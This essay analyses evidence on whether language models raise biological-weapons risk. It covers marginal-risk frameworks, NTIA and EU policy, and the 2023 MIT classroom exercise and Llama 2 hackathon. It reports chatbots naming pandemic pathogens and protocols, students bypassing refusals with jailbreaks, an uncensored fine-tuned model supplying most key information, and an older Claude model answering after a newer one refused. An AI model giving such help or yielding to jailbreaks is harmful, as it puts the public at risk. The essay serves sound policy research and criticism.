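In his ruling, Warren gives the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The photograph was easy for anyone to find, but hardly any of the magazine's readers could have used it as Taylor did.

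A defender can show that information is findable by giving the search that turns it up, but findability depends on who is searching. An expert may find it in seconds by searching for the name of a technique that a beginner may not know to look for. When Google's biologists established that Esvelt's chats contained public information, they may have shown only that biologists could find it. A fairer test would give the original goal to people like the feared attacker and see what they find with a search engine.

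A reader who finds several answers must still choose between them. According to Warren, public sources before Morland's article suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none correctly described the type the United States used. A reader without the right background could not have known which parts to trust. Readers of the much simpler bomb-making texts of the 1990s had the same problem. The Justice Department quotes a newsgroup user who complained that he had nearly blown his arms off following a posted recipe. It also describes two boys, aged 11 and 14, who were badly burned trying to follow instructions they found online.

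Using information can require work that no published source has done. Textbooks give the equations for how particles spread in the air, but ChatGPT applied such reasoning to pollen over a particular city. OpenAI may be right that the result wouldn't help an attacker, but the equations being public is little reason to think so, since someone would still have had to choose the right ones, find the inputs and do the calculation.

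Defenders can reasonably reply that models add their own errors, and that long answers leave more room for them. If an answer had 50 necessary instructions, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, all 50 would be correct only about 8% of the time. A beginner with the flawed 8,000-word protocol from Google's Deep Research might have done better with a single good paper.

Whether a model's errors cancel out its help depends on how well the person can spot them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone has a 30% chance of finding the correct method alone. With a model, they accept its answer unless they notice a mistake, and then they go back to searching. If the model is right with probability *a* and the person notices a wrong answer with probability *d*, their chance of finding the correct method is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × 0.3.

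| How often the model is right | Person who notices 20% of wrong answers | Person who notices 90% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 53% | 64% |
| 80% | 81% | 85% |

A poor model makes the first person worse off and the second person better off, even though all the information is public in every row of the table. Someone who noticed 90% of errors would probably start above 30% and have less to gain. With a good model, the difference between the two people nearly disappears. The reply about errors was therefore stronger when models were less accurate, and errors protect better against novices than against people with training. The reply also leaves out the mistakes in public sources, which the 30% in the table already includes. A model that makes many errors can still be an improvement on a search that turns up more of them.

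### Why companies restrict answers they call harmless

The companies' replies are hard to reconcile with the restrictions on their products. Google told the Times that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" of the questions, including the request for the virus protocol. Anthropic changed Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular agricultural threat. Before ChatGPT modelled the pollen, its output had described modelling the spread of biological material as "too easy to repurpose for harm". If the answers are public and harmless, it is hard to see what the restrictions achieve.

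Speaking for Anthropic, Sanderford explained that the company set aggressive thresholds for refusing biological questions, "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". A company has to set its filters before it knows who will ask or what the model will say, so it may refuse a whole class of questions because a few of the answers could help someone. It can later look at a particular answer and decide that it would not have helped. Warren reasoned similarly about *The Progressive*. He thought that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. This difference weighed heavily in his decision to stop an article that he doubted was a usable guide.

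Precaution explains the restrictions, but it also weakens the companies' assurances. A company that refuses a class of questions because it can't rule out helping an attacker can hardly be certain that its earlier answers to them helped nobody. Calling those answers "probably not harmful" would fit its conduct better than calling them "not harmful". The companies may also have acted out of self-interest, since they benefit from calling past answers harmless when a reporter asks and from looking strict afterwards. The Times article doesn't show which motive mattered more.

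The restrictions can also be inconsistent. When Claude refused the Times's questions about the agricultural threat, it offered to continue with an earlier version. Sanderford said this was deliberate, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The older model then described the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage to a crop.

Much of the burden of this caution falls on researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped several scientists that year from using its models for research that could have helped develop biological weapons (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, New York Times). The company said it could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate, since the same research can lead to vaccines. American law on bomb-making instructions avoids part of this problem because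 it depends on what the person passing them on intends or knows. A chatbot company usually doesn't know what its users intend, so it restricts by subject. Esvelt wants companies to go further by withholding a wider range of biological information from the public and sharing it only with users they have approved.

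## The case for counting only the added risk

Harris's transcript and the search results Zuckerberg had in mind could not show whether Llama 2 made a weapon more likely. People who hold a third view therefore conclude that policy should rest on marginal risk, meaning what a model adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that without such steps, researchers can study the same models and reach opposite conclusions, because some notice that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and others notice that the internet does too.

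### The six steps

The steps adapt threat modelling, a method that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how.

1. **Threat.** The analyst says who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. Harris would have had to say whether he meant a lone beginner or a trained group, and which part of the work Llama 2 would help them with.
2. **Existing risk.** The analyst estimates how much of this harm happens, or could happen, without open models. The small number of biological attacks since 1970 belongs here.
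3. **Existing defences.** For email scams these include spam filters. For biology they include controls on buying raw materials and on benchtop machines that make DNA.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** The analyst compares the model with a baseline, which could be web search, a closed model, or the same model offered only through a company's servers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed version would be safe, since its safeguards can fail too.
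5. **Ease of defending.** New defences may cancel some of the added risk, and the model itself may help to build them.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the estimate takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

The fourth step contains the comparison that both men left out. The fifth matters for policy because two models could add the same risk but need different responses. If screening synthetic DNA orders would stop most of the extra attacks, a government might be better off requiring screening than restricting the model.

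Counting only the added risk doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two other kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk of open models to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can adapt open image models to depict a particular person, many of the models run on a laptop or phone, and plausible defences seem hard to find.

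### How the biosecurity evidence scored

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For biosecurity, they graded a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on whether releasing model weights would give many people access to pandemic viruses.

| Step | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear | Untrained individuals could obtain and create pandemic pathogens |
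| Existing risk | Absent | No analysis of how someone would attempt this without a model |
| Existing defences | Partial | Some obstacles discussed, but not controls on materials or DNA machines |
| Evidence of added risk | Absent | No comparison with information on the internet |
| Ease of defending | Absent | Liability and insurance proposed, without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent | No analysis of how future models or the internet would change the result |

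These grades measure how complete an argument is. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a gap does not make a study wrong, but that a study with a gap is not enough on its own to show that open models add risk. It is also not enough to show that they add none, so the table is not evidence of safety.

The table also covers only one biosecurity study. Experiments by RAND and OpenAI, which did compare people with and without a model, are cited in a footnote as finding no significant increase in access to information. They bear directly on the fourth step, and it would have been useful to assess them on the other five.

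The list of authors includes Joelle Pineau of Meta, which released Llama 2, and people from other organisations that build or host open models. This is a reason to check the choice of examples, though it doesn't affect the logic of the six steps.

### What two reviews concluded

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence a year later in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025). Kapoor and Bommasani co-wrote both this review and the framework paper, so the review is not an independent check on the framework paper.

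They found four studies in which people used language models to plan or gather information for a biological attack. One had no internet-only comparison. Of the other three, two found no statistically significant uplift, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without enough detail to tell whether it was significant. In the caption to their summary table, they say that every study with a comparison found a non-significant increase, which the Anthropic result doesn't establish. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three, so a weakness in its methods could affect them all.

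Peppin and colleagues mainly object that this research looked only at information. They knew of no experiment on how a model's information affects the later steps towards an attack, and they recommend studying the whole chain, including materials, skills and laboratories. They also want more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology.

To show how high the later barriers are, they cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. One of their two sources is testimony to the US Senate by Kevin Esvelt, who warns in its title of "agents as lethal as nuclear devices". The figure is reassuring only if a model can't add many people to the 30,000.

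Peppin and colleagues call biological harm from AI a future risk and say the evidence does not support popular fears about current models. Their review covers only four studies, one lacking a comparison and another lacking details, so its conclusion reflects how little research existed as much as it reflects the danger. They warn against taking their findings as a dismissal of the risk, which they say "would be irresponsible".

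The US government had considered the same evidence a year earlier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked for a report on open-weight models from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments and used a stricter definition of marginal risk than Kapoor and colleagues did. A risk counts only if it meets three conditions:

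- It is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
- It is greater for large general-purpose models than for smaller ones or for other technology, such as search engines.
- Future open-weight models would add it to whatever risk comes from weights that developers have already released.

NTIA recommended that the government monitor open weights for now rather than restrict them. Its account of weapons is not quite consistent. It says that no current model offered uplift over public sources on the internet, but also that it "remains unclear" how information from open models compares with what people can find through search engines and closed models. The second statement fits the research of the time better.

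The report leaves the exact thresholds for restriction to later work, but it indicates what evidence could change its advice. Future models might be more dangerous if they are trained on confidential, proprietary or carefully selected data relevant to weapons, or if they are much better at multi-step reasoning. The report also recommends that the government track how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, and restrict access or take other measures if monitoring shows heightened risk.

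Within a year, developers were selling models trained to reason in steps. According to Peppin and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its deep research product could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That finding is about the product's ability to help experts and does not show marginal risk, but by NTIA's reasoning it was a good reason to reassess the risk.

### What policy documents ask for

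Policy documents often use phrases that sound like marginal risk without saying what the model should be compared with.

| Document | Wording or test | Does it require a comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "Lowering" implies one, but the definition gives no baseline |
| NTIA report (2024) | Risk beyond closed models, other technology and weights already released | Yes, with all three |
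| *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) | AI lowers some barriers, but its real-world impact "remains unclear" | It summarises evidence and sets no legal test |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Developers must always consider chemical and biological risks | Not for a risk to go on the list |

The executive order, since rescinded, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example of such a risk was substantially lowering the barrier to weapons. The definition did not specify whether the barrier had to be lower than it was before chatbots, before the last model, or before the internet, and a regulator could probably have applied it to a very capable model without measuring the change from any of these baselines. The definition also covered models with safeguards, so it did not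 confuse refusal with capability, and a developer could not escape it by training a model to refuse.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters call it voluntary in a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers who sign must always identify a specified set of risks, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must then gather information that doesn't depend on the model. Suggested methods include web searches, literature reviews and a market analysis of what other models can do, so at this stage developers may compare their model with others but don't have to. The Commission's press release, quoted by ASIS International, an association for security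 professionals, mentions "lowering barriers" to chemical or biological weapons, again without stating a baseline.

A copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki says the code exempts models from independent evaluation if they are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The developer benefits from this comparison and has to demonstrate that it holds.

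Summaries can make the wording even less precise. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the *International AI Safety Report* expects future open-weight models to aid moderately skilled people in biological experiments. A model can aid someone without giving any uplift if they would have found equally good help elsewhere.

### When every release becomes the next baseline

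The most common objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves. OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how this can happen. Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI first trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, then released it after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. They call this standard "a moving target".

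*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the larger version of gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading Chinese open models scored about the same. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So gpt-oss added little to what was already available, even though existing models were close to expert level on that test.

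Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of success before any language model exists, and that a rule blocks any release that adds more than 0.25 percentage points to that chance. If ten successive releases each add 0.2 points, all ten pass, but together they double the attacker's chance to 4%.

NTIA defends a moving baseline on the grounds that a restriction can't recall weights people have already downloaded, so a government deciding whether to restrict future models need only count the future increase. That is reasonable for that decision, but a health ministry deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know about the whole 4%, and so does a legislature deciding whether the earlier releases were a mistake. An analyst can answer most of this objection by reporting both the increase over the last model and the increase since a fixed date. NTIA also says that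 the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

The added risk also depends on who is deciding. If two companies are about to release equally capable open models, each can truthfully say that its release will add almost nothing, because the other's will be available anyway. A regulator who could stop both would count the whole increase in risk. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations.

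If the baseline is a closed model, a difference that was small on release day can also grow later, because only the closed model's developer can still add safeguards after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends repeating the comparison when specified changes occur. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically measure models against a baseline at all.

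### Slow trials and the burden of proof

Good experiments take time because researchers have to recruit people, give them weeks or months to work, and analyse the results. By then, developers may have released several better models. NTIA warned that governments face the same difficulty, since evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after the dangerous model had arrived.

NTIA partly addresses this by treating closed models as an early warning, because open models are likely to reach similar abilities months or years later. If researchers test the best closed model as soon as it appears, the result may be ready before anyone can download an equivalent. This works only while the gap between closed and open models is longer than the trial, and the gpt-oss scores suggest that on some tests there is hardly any gap. The EU code instead calls for quick, mostly automated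 tests throughout a model's development and a full assessment before release. Quick tests can keep up with developers, but they mostly measure capability, and someone still has to estimate how much it would add to what a real person can already do.

While the evidence is missing, the outcome depends on who has to provide it. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to consider further intervention once research shows that the added risk is significant, and they oppose heavy burdens on open developers without sufficient justification. This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The EU code recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, which moves some of the burden of proof to developers.

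The choice of who must prove their case can decide whether a model is released before anyone has done an experiment. Demanding proof that a model will contribute to an attack usually means release, and demanding proof that it never will usually means restriction, because few people can prove the first and nobody can prove the second. NTIA found the evidence insufficient to show that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be, and advised against them for now. That advice followed from treating openness as the default, and a government with the opposite default could have restricted open weights after reading the same report.

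Supporters of marginal risk can reply that the burden of proof can vary with the decision. A government could ask for modest evidence before requiring a short delay and much stronger evidence before a permanent ban, because it can reverse a delay. For the same reason, it could ask more of a developer who plans to release weights than of one who keeps control of the model. Özcan and colleagues propose something like this, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Somebody has to choose the thresholds, and the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

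### Chances too small for a trial

Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a biological weapon from 0.1% to 0.2% (again, invented figures). Even if the experiment were ethical, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% statistical power) by the usual statistical standard. But if 1,000 people a year tried, the model would lead to one more success a year on average, and one could be catastrophic. An ordinary trial would almost certainly show no significant difference, and a policy that treated that result as proof of zero added risk would be wrong.

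Researchers can test intermediate tasks instead, where success is more common and a smaller study can therefore detect a change. They can also model the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a scenario in which nobody uses a language model, estimates each part of it from historical frequencies, case studies and experts' judgement, and then estimates what changes when the attacker has one. This method can estimate probabilities far too small for a trial to detect, but for events as rare as biological attacks it relies heavily on the experts. Its sixth step requires stating their assumptions, which at least lets other people see which guesses matter most.

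The LessWrong post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is an average over many possible outcomes, most of which involve no attack.

The estimate starts from COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people, and assumes that the models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require a rise of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. The author calls the figure quite uncertain because it depends on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter doubted that there are many, since terrorists rarely use even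 the simpler destructive methods available to them, while another thought 0.1% was too low.

The estimate also depends on its baseline, in which nobody releases such models openly and closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that sophisticated attackers can jailbreak closed models about half the time. If that is right, open release would add fewer deaths than the post suggests.

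Even so, the author advises people who are mainly worried about losing control of AI not to campaign against releasing these models. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and argues that open weights reduce it by letting outside researchers study and modify advanced models and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. The author also thinks a fight with supporters of open models would damage the campaigners politically. The author won't campaign for release either, since that would mean accepting many deaths for an uncertain benefit, and prefers pressing companies to keep their safety promises, removing virology data from training, and screening DNA orders. The author thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, or can copy themselves and operate without human help, and is somewhat less certain about models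 that can speed up research into new biological weapons. Even then, the author is unsure whether campaigning against release would be a good idea, partly because large companies and governments probably wouldn't want to release such models anyway.

A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, so the world could get much of the benefit without the most dangerous releases. If so, the case for accepting the deaths is much weaker.

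Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, and the post shows that those benefits can determine whether release is justified. Its author thinks 100,000 expected deaths a year would make release harmful if it did not reduce larger dangers later. Someone who accepted the estimate of deaths but put the chance of an AI takeover at 1% could conclude that developers should keep the weights closed.

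## The 2023 pandemic-virus demonstrations and the dispute over them

Estimating how many deaths open release would cause requires evidence of how much a model helps its user. In 2023, much of the public evidence came from two demonstrations in which people questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic, neither of which had a comparison group. The two teams shared members, including Kevin Esvelt, who later gave the New York Times several transcripts.

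### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier demonstration, which took place in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. People with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had an hour to get chatbots, including GPT-4 and several open models, to explain how somebody could choose and obtain an agent likely to cause a pandemic. The researchers based their paper on the groups' reports of what they had found.

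The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' account of chatbots suggesting four pathogens within an hour comes from this exercise. The chatbots also pointed to published protocols and suggested what a person without laboratory skills could do instead. The researchers did some checking of whether the answers were correct. They judged that the four viruses were among those that most worry experts, and that an expert would have picked the same protocols. They also noticed that the chatbots had missed a requirement that makes one of the four harder to produce.

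Refusals were barely an obstacle. The chatbots gave most of their answers freely. Two groups used jailbreaks they had found online, and the third never encountered a refusal.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as someone credibly identifies them. This is a large claim to rest on what they call a "qualitative classroom exercise". The students could also use search engines on their own devices, and no group had search alone, so the results can't separate the effect of the chatbots from that of search. The students had also heard experts discuss biological risks earlier in the course, which may have helped them know what to ask. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions. The researchers acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing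 a pandemic, although they attributed this mainly to limited public knowledge of which viruses would cause one.

Some of their recommendations depend on the claim more than others. They wanted outside experts to evaluate new models, and developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, which they thought made up less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large biomedical database. Both measures are much less useful if chatbots add nothing to search. But they also wanted companies to screen every order for synthetic DNA, which would obstruct even an attacker who had learned everything from a library.

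### The hackathon

In October 2023, Gopal and colleagues published a similar test of Llama 2, the model Harris had described to senators the month before. They wanted to know whether releasing a model's weights would help people misuse it even if its developer had trained it to refuse. Kapoor and colleagues later graded this paper as lacking any comparison with information on the internet.

The team ran a hackathon for participants who knew more biology than the MIT students, with backgrounds ranging from college to graduate level. The organisers gave them between one and three hours to find out how to obtain and release a virus that had once caused a pandemic and had since been reconstructed by scientists. Participants were told to make their pretended malicious intentions plain in what they typed.

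Each participant entered prompts into two versions of Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, running side by side. The team called one "Base", a word developers usually use for a model they have not yet trained to refuse, but this one did refuse. They called the other, an uncensored version, "Spicy".

The team had also trained Spicy on published virology, a fact missing from both the abstract and the summary. A co-author who posts on the forum LessWrong as "a g" later explained that they expected future attackers to do the same, because having a model digest the scientific literature would be easier than reading it all.

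For scoring, Esvelt had outlined several routes to the virus in advance and drawn up a checklist, and other team members reviewed the participants' chat logs. If participants had not obtained information key to one of the routes, the team asked Spicy for it directly to see whether the model could have supplied it.

Base typically rejected the malicious prompts. Spicy gave some participants nearly all the key information, though nobody got all of it. It summarised papers, suggested search terms and estimated a budget. It also invented facts and citations, and the team reported that participants wasted considerable time on these. In the team's own tests, Spicy could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses".

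The participants' logs show what people with some knowledge of biology could get out of the model in an afternoon. The team already had the checklist when it wrote its follow-up prompts, so those prompts are a reasonable test of the model's capability, but they don't show that a participant with more time would have got the same answers.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the means of obtaining pandemic agents, however good the safeguards were at release. They thought the models then available had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but said without qualification that future models would.

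Gopal and colleagues proposed making developers liable if a model whose weights they had released, or had failed to protect from theft, contributed to a catastrophe above a set threshold of deaths or economic damage. Developers would be liable regardless of who had misused the model and even if they were not at fault. Owners of nuclear power plants already bear this kind of liability. Developers would also have to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand good evaluations and let them charge less for models with little ability in biology. They thought that without such a law, blame for a pandemic might fall on whoever had removed the safeguards, probably an unknown person who could not pay for the damage.

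### The revision of 1 November

Critics responded within days, and on 1 November the authors posted a revised version.

| | October version | Version of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Asks about releasing the weights of "large language models" | Asks about releasing the weights of "future large language models" |
| Question in the abstract | Will releasing weights help "future malicious actors" cause mass death? | Will it help malicious actors use "more capable future models" to do so? |
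| Conclusion in the abstract | Releasing "advanced foundation models" will spread "knowledge" sufficient to acquire pandemic agents | Releasing "future, more capable foundation models" will spread "capabilities" sufficient to acquire them |
| Virology training | The text describes it | The text adds that it made little difference |

The October abstract referred to future attackers, who could still use Llama 2. The November version refers instead to future models, which makes it much harder to read the paper as a claim about Llama 2. The idea that future models would be more capable was already in the October abstract, so the revision only made it clearer.

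The revised conclusion covers fewer models than the original, but changing "knowledge" to "capabilities" made the claim about them stronger. A checklist of information can at least show that a model supplied knowledge. The capability to acquire a virus also requires money, materials and skill, none of which the hackathon tested.

The team added the statement about virology training in response to a complaint that it had trained the model on dangerous material and then criticized the model for producing it. According to a g, the team had compared how much of the route Spicy and a jailbroken Base each revealed, and was surprised to find that the extra training had not appreciably helped. The revised paper did not yet include this comparison. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, one of the most persistent critics, objected that the team had added a convenient finding without showing how it knew this.

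If the finding is right, it answers the complaint, since Llama 2 already contained whatever Spicy revealed. But it also means that a jailbreak extracted about as much from the model as modifying it did. For this model on this task, access to the weights would then have added convenience and permanence (nobody can patch a downloaded copy) more than information. 1a3orn also concluded that developers could safely release a model trained without virology, because adding the papers afterwards would not teach it much. One unsuccessful attempt, on a model that had probably already seen a good deal of virology, is weak evidence for that.

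### The missing group

The main criticism was that nobody had tried the same task with only a search engine, so the hackathon could not show how far the participants would have got without Llama 2. The comparison mattered because the paper itself stated that public sources held enough information to map out several feasible ways of getting the virus.

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how well participants with only Google would do. One predicted that they would not be very successful. Another expected them to do better than those using Llama 2, because the model made so many errors. A third argued that even Google was too weak a baseline, because a real attacker could also read textbooks, take a class at a community laboratory, ask an ordinary chatbot innocent questions about biology, or pay a struggling graduate student to explain things. This commenter guessed that an uncensored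 model would help with roughly the first five hours of a 5,000-hour project. That is 0.1% of the total, but the help could matter more than that for a confused beginner who might otherwise give up during those hours.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a separate objection about the need for a user who could spot wrong answers, taking the 30-minute claim to mean that Spicy could guide only people who already knew what to do. This is slightly too strong, because someone can notice an error without knowing the correct answer, for instance by finding that a citation doesn't exist. But the authors had outlined the routes beforehand, and few people would have been better placed to disregard wrong answers. Their 30 minutes is therefore close to a best case, and the hours that participants lost to invented facts better indicate what ordinary users would have experienced in 2023.

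Critics also thought the policy went far beyond the data. To get from the hackathon to liability for releasing weights, a reader has to accept three things:

1. People can cheaply remove a released model's refusals.
2. Future models will know much more and make fewer mistakes.
3. That knowledge will bring a pandemic agent within reach of people whom other sources would not have helped enough.

The hackathon supports the first claim, which hardly anyone in the dispute denied. The second is a forecast, and even in 2023 it was fairly likely to prove correct. The dispute was about the third claim, on which the hackathon provided no evidence.

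1a3orn made the point with a thought experiment. Suppose that web search had not existed until 2020, and that worried biologists had then run a hackathon with the first search engine. The participants would have found a lot of alarming material that they couldn't have found before, and the biologists could have written much the same paper, calling for restrictions on search. A test that any useful source of information would fail can't show that language models are especially dangerous. In the paper's defence, a g pointed out that search engines do remove some results, such as leaked personal information, even when people can still find the same material elsewhere. Asking an information tool to withhold public material therefore has precedent, and the disagreement is about how much a given restriction achieves and what its drawbacks are.

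Jeff Kaufman worked with several of the authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and liked a number of things about the paper. But in *Public Weights?* (2023), a personal blog post, he complained that it was unclear whether the paper's message was that publishing weights lets other people remove the safeguards, or that current models without safeguards already help people towards a pandemic. He thought the paper demonstrated the first point fairly well. He argued that if the authors had only wanted to know whether the model would answer, they could have asked it themselves. In his view, running a hackathon implied that they were testing the second point, which required a comparison group without a language model.

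Kaufman expected such a group to do quite a bit worse, because a model can pull together material scattered across many sources. He had set up a prediction market on the question, and traders were giving his view only a 17% chance. He expected that within a few years anyone with a good graphics card could have a "personal amoral virologist advisor", and he saw no way to prevent this without giving up open models. He thought that would be a great loss, but he was not defending open release.

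The revised text supports his complaint. The authors added "future" to the title but still wrote that "current - and especially future" models can help people quickly judge whether an idea is feasible, which is a claim about Llama 2 as well as its successors.

### What the authors conceded and what they defended

A co-author almost completely conceded the criticism about the missing control group, agreeing that a group using Google would have made the paper substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one beforehand but decided against it "for various reasons", which the co-author did not list. Without a control group, the paper did not support the assumption that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts.

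The team was considering running a control group afterwards. a g noted that publication might bias the result, but at least not towards overstating the danger. People who had seen the paper might do better with a search engine than they otherwise would have, which would make the model's advantage look smaller.

In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the authors still argued that models would improve, that people already preferred them to search engines for many purposes, and that it would be too late to act once a developer had published a model's weights. The author said the central claim had never been that Llama 2 beat a search engine. The author thought it probably did, but was quite uncertain, because its help with planning had to be weighed against its tendency to mislead people.

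a g also argued that critics misunderstood what models are good for. They are useful as cheap experts whom a person can question, and it matters less whether each fact they give is new. The co-author recalled that on first joining a synthetic biology laboratory, most of the questions worth asking a senior student were about which method to use to check that an experiment had worked, and few were about how to hold the equipment. A chatbot could answer many of those. Anyone confident that models would not help with weapons should therefore say whether they would also bet on models having no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years.

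The challenge is fair, and 1a3orn's answer was better than a flat denial. If the dangerous help is ordinary laboratory advice, closed models already give it to anyone who leaves out the word "weapon", and restricting open weights would not change that. 1a3orn doubted that a model willing to discuss weapons openly would add much to one that merely taught biology well. For a rule about weights to accomplish much, a g needs either that difference to be large or closed models to become much better at recognising dangerous projects from harmless-looking questions. Nobody in the exchange had measured the difference or how well closed models recognise such projects.

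Another argument for the authors' side was that somebody who wants to cause harm might spend two hours with an uncensored model, learn that biology is a feasible way to do it, and start a project they would never otherwise have considered. Uplift concerns a person who is already trying, so it leaves out any increase in the number of people who try. A hackathon can't measure this effect because the organisers assign the goal, and most controlled trials have the same limitation.

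The two sides also disagreed about whether compulsory insurance was a moderate policy. The paper presented it as more modest than a ban, since a developer who could show that a model was safe would pay little. 1a3orn thought it would amount to a ban, and argued that if the law had required such insurance for open-source software in 1995, hardly anyone would have released any. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the proposed liability would begin only at catastrophic damage, and very little software from 1995 could have caused that. But insurers would have had no past catastrophes to base a price on, and might have refused to cover open models at all.

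The most revealing reply was about why the hackathon was held. The co-author a g accepted that the paper could perhaps have made the same argument without it, by reporting that experts found the model able to describe a route to the virus and believed it could do some of this for non-experts too. But a g thought policymakers would have found the point less clear. This suggests that the hackathon served partly as an illustration. Illustrating a forecast is legitimate, but a legislator who reads that participants obtained nearly all the key information will probably take it as a measurement of risk.

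### Where the citations led

1a3orn suspected that policy writers were making the same mistake. The essay "Propaganda or Science" examines the citations in one 2023 paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, partly because of biological weapons. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological weapons that could be found, and checked whether each source showed that models supply information people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of that information is what holds attackers back.

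One claim was that models could reduce the human expertise needed for dangerous virology research. The footnote cited a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues that had no comparison group. 1a3orn found the same exercise cited in a Center for AI Safety report and in a statement issued after a meeting on AI and biosecurity. Someone who read several of these documents could easily have thought there were several studies.

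Seger and colleagues also wrote that highly capable models could make it easier for non-experts to get hold of known biological weapons, citing *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). That paper reports no experiment. It gives sensible reasons why a model might teach better than a search engine: a model can combine many sources, adjust its explanations to a beginner, and bring up things the user did not know to ask about. It suggests that a bioweapons effort by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo may have failed partly because its lead scientist misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working on. But it says that whether current models teach such topics better than search engines "remains an open question". Another of its points about language models rests on the same MIT classroom exercise.

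A third claim, based on a post on Anthropic's website, was that testing of Claude 2 had identified significant potential for biosecurity risk. Experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's models, and Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with internet access alone. Unlike the other two sources, Anthropic claimed a result for the right comparison. But it did not publish the data, and 1a3orn could not tell whether anyone had spent a similar 150 hours on the internet. 1a3orn counted the post as some evidence, but too little to base a law on.

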